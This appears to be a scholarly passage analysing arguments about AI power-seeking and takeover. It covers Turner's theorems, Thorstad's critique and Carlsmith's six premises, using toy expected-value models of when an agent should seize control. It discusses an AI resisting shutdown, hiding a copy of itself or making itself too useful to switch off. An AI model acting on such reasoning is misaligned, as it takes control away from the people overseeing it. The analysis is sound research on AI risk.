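The sisters' power conflicts only where the house is concerned. If Ana learns a trade, she gains options without taking any from Bea. And even where their power does conflict, they may do better not to fight over it. Suppose either could go to court for sole control of the house. Having her way is worth 1 to each of them and losing is worth 0, but a lawsuit costs the sister who brings it 0.1 whatever happens. They could also agree on a compromise worth 0.6 to each, in which Bea stays and slowly buys her sister's share. For Ana, suing is then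 worth 0.9 if she wins and −0.1 if she loses, so she needs a chance better than

(0.6 + 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 70 per cent

If Ana and Bea each have an even chance in court, neither should sue. If Ana finds a lawyer who gives her an 80 per cent chance, she should sue unless Bea offers her a better deal.

Fear can also make it rational for Ana to sue, even without a better lawyer. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that Bea will sue first, and that whoever sues first will win. Waiting is then worth only 0.3 to her. Her threshold falls to 40 per cent, so she should sue even if her chance in court is only even, although both sisters preferred the compromise. Hobbes argued similarly that people without a common protector must seek more power to keep what they have.

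The example also suggests when an agent's search for power would harm others, as Turner and colleagues conjectured. A machine that is no stronger than the people around it has good reason to trade with them. If it became so capable that it would almost certainly win a conflict, it would have reason to compromise only if it gained nearly as much from compromise as from control, would lose a lot by fighting, or cared about the people it would harm. People might still have something to offer, since Gallow points out that humans could threaten some of Sia's desires but help with others. He adds that other agents tend to force more decisions on her, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices for her.

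### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe requires agents that seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent can have good reason to seek some power without going that far, because as it gains power it has more to lose and less left to gain. Suppose staying in its present position is worth 0.1 to an agent, a comfortable position 0.5, a dominant one 0.9 and total control 1, and that any failed attempt leaves it with nothing. If it considers one step at a time, it should try for comfort only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent, for dominance only if it is above about 56 per cent, and for total control only if it is above 90 per cent.

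An agent that already has power may still seek more, because power also tends to improve its chance of success. A dominant agent might be 95 per cent sure of taking full control. Whether an agent stops depends on which grows faster as it gains power, its chance of success or the chance it needs to make the attempt worthwhile.

Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of *premise shifting*, because they set out to support a claim about disempowerment but argue for one about shutdown. He thinks their results fit most naturally with the claim that an agent would probably resist shutdown if it were already pursuing goals that would disempower humanity. That claim would help explain why people couldn't stop such an agent, but it wouldn't show that agents are likely to have such goals.

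Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is that agents that want to keep their options open might need as many resources as possible, both to use them and to stop people from using them to limit those options. But disempowering people could also close off options, and an agent might value its options without being willing to cause a catastrophe to preserve them. The second is that the theorems define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, so agents that seek power will try to put themselves in a better position to get what they want. Thorstad replies that this is equally true of an agent that wants to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

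The charge is fair as a criticism of the conjecture, but his version of the shutdown claim is narrower than the theorems support. The theorems cover most rewards in certain environments, including rewards that have nothing to do with harming people. An agent with a harmless goal might therefore resist shutdown too, which could bring it into conflict with the people trying to switch it off. To conclude that this would end in catastrophe, one would still have to show that the agent would do best by disempowering everyone, rather than by hiding a copy of itself or making itself too useful to switch off.

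Carlsmith separates these steps in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2025), a version of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* less than half as long as the original. As Thorstad restates it, the argument has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable price, AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
2. They will have strong incentives to build them.
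3. It will be much harder to build such systems with the right aims than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity is completely disempowered.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith puts the amount of power that systems seek and the amount that humans lose in separate premises, so he doesn't have to infer complete disempowerment from a general tendency to keep options open. The fourth premise is also about some systems, not most. If people run a thousand systems and only one in a hundred would find it rational to try to seize power, about ten would try. The fifth premise could be true even if no system aimed at total control, because many systems that each took a moderate amount of power could together leave people with very little.

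Thorstad replies that Carlsmith and others defend the third and fourth premises partly by appeal to convergence. They argue that misaligned systems will seek power because power is valuable for many goals, and that alignment is hard because few useful goals make power worthless. If those arguments fail, the premises need other support, even when they are stated separately. It also isn't enough to show that systems will be misaligned to some degree, because a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous.

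He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent cares much too little about some of the ways humans could lose power. In *rapid swamping*, an agent values some other goal so much that the progress it could realistically make toward that goal outweighs the harm.

Suppose an agent can expect 10 units of whatever it wants if it cooperates with people, 100 if it takes control, and none if it tries to take control and fails. If it counts the harm of taking control as −95, success is worth only 5, so it would never try. In underweighting, the agent counts the same harm as only −30, so success is worth 70 and it should try if its chance of success is better than about 14 per cent. In swamping, the agent still counts the harm as −95 but could get 1,000 units by taking control, so success is worth 905 and a chance of just over 1 per cent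 is enough.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce agents whose values are so badly wrong. But no fixed weight on the harm will protect people from an agent that always wants more of something and could get enough of it by taking control. Carlsmith compares building such systems to creating a second advanced species that might be much more powerful than humans and that humans might not be able to control. This comparison mainly supports a high chance of success, *p*, but whether *p* is high enough depends on what the agents want and what they could have without a fight.
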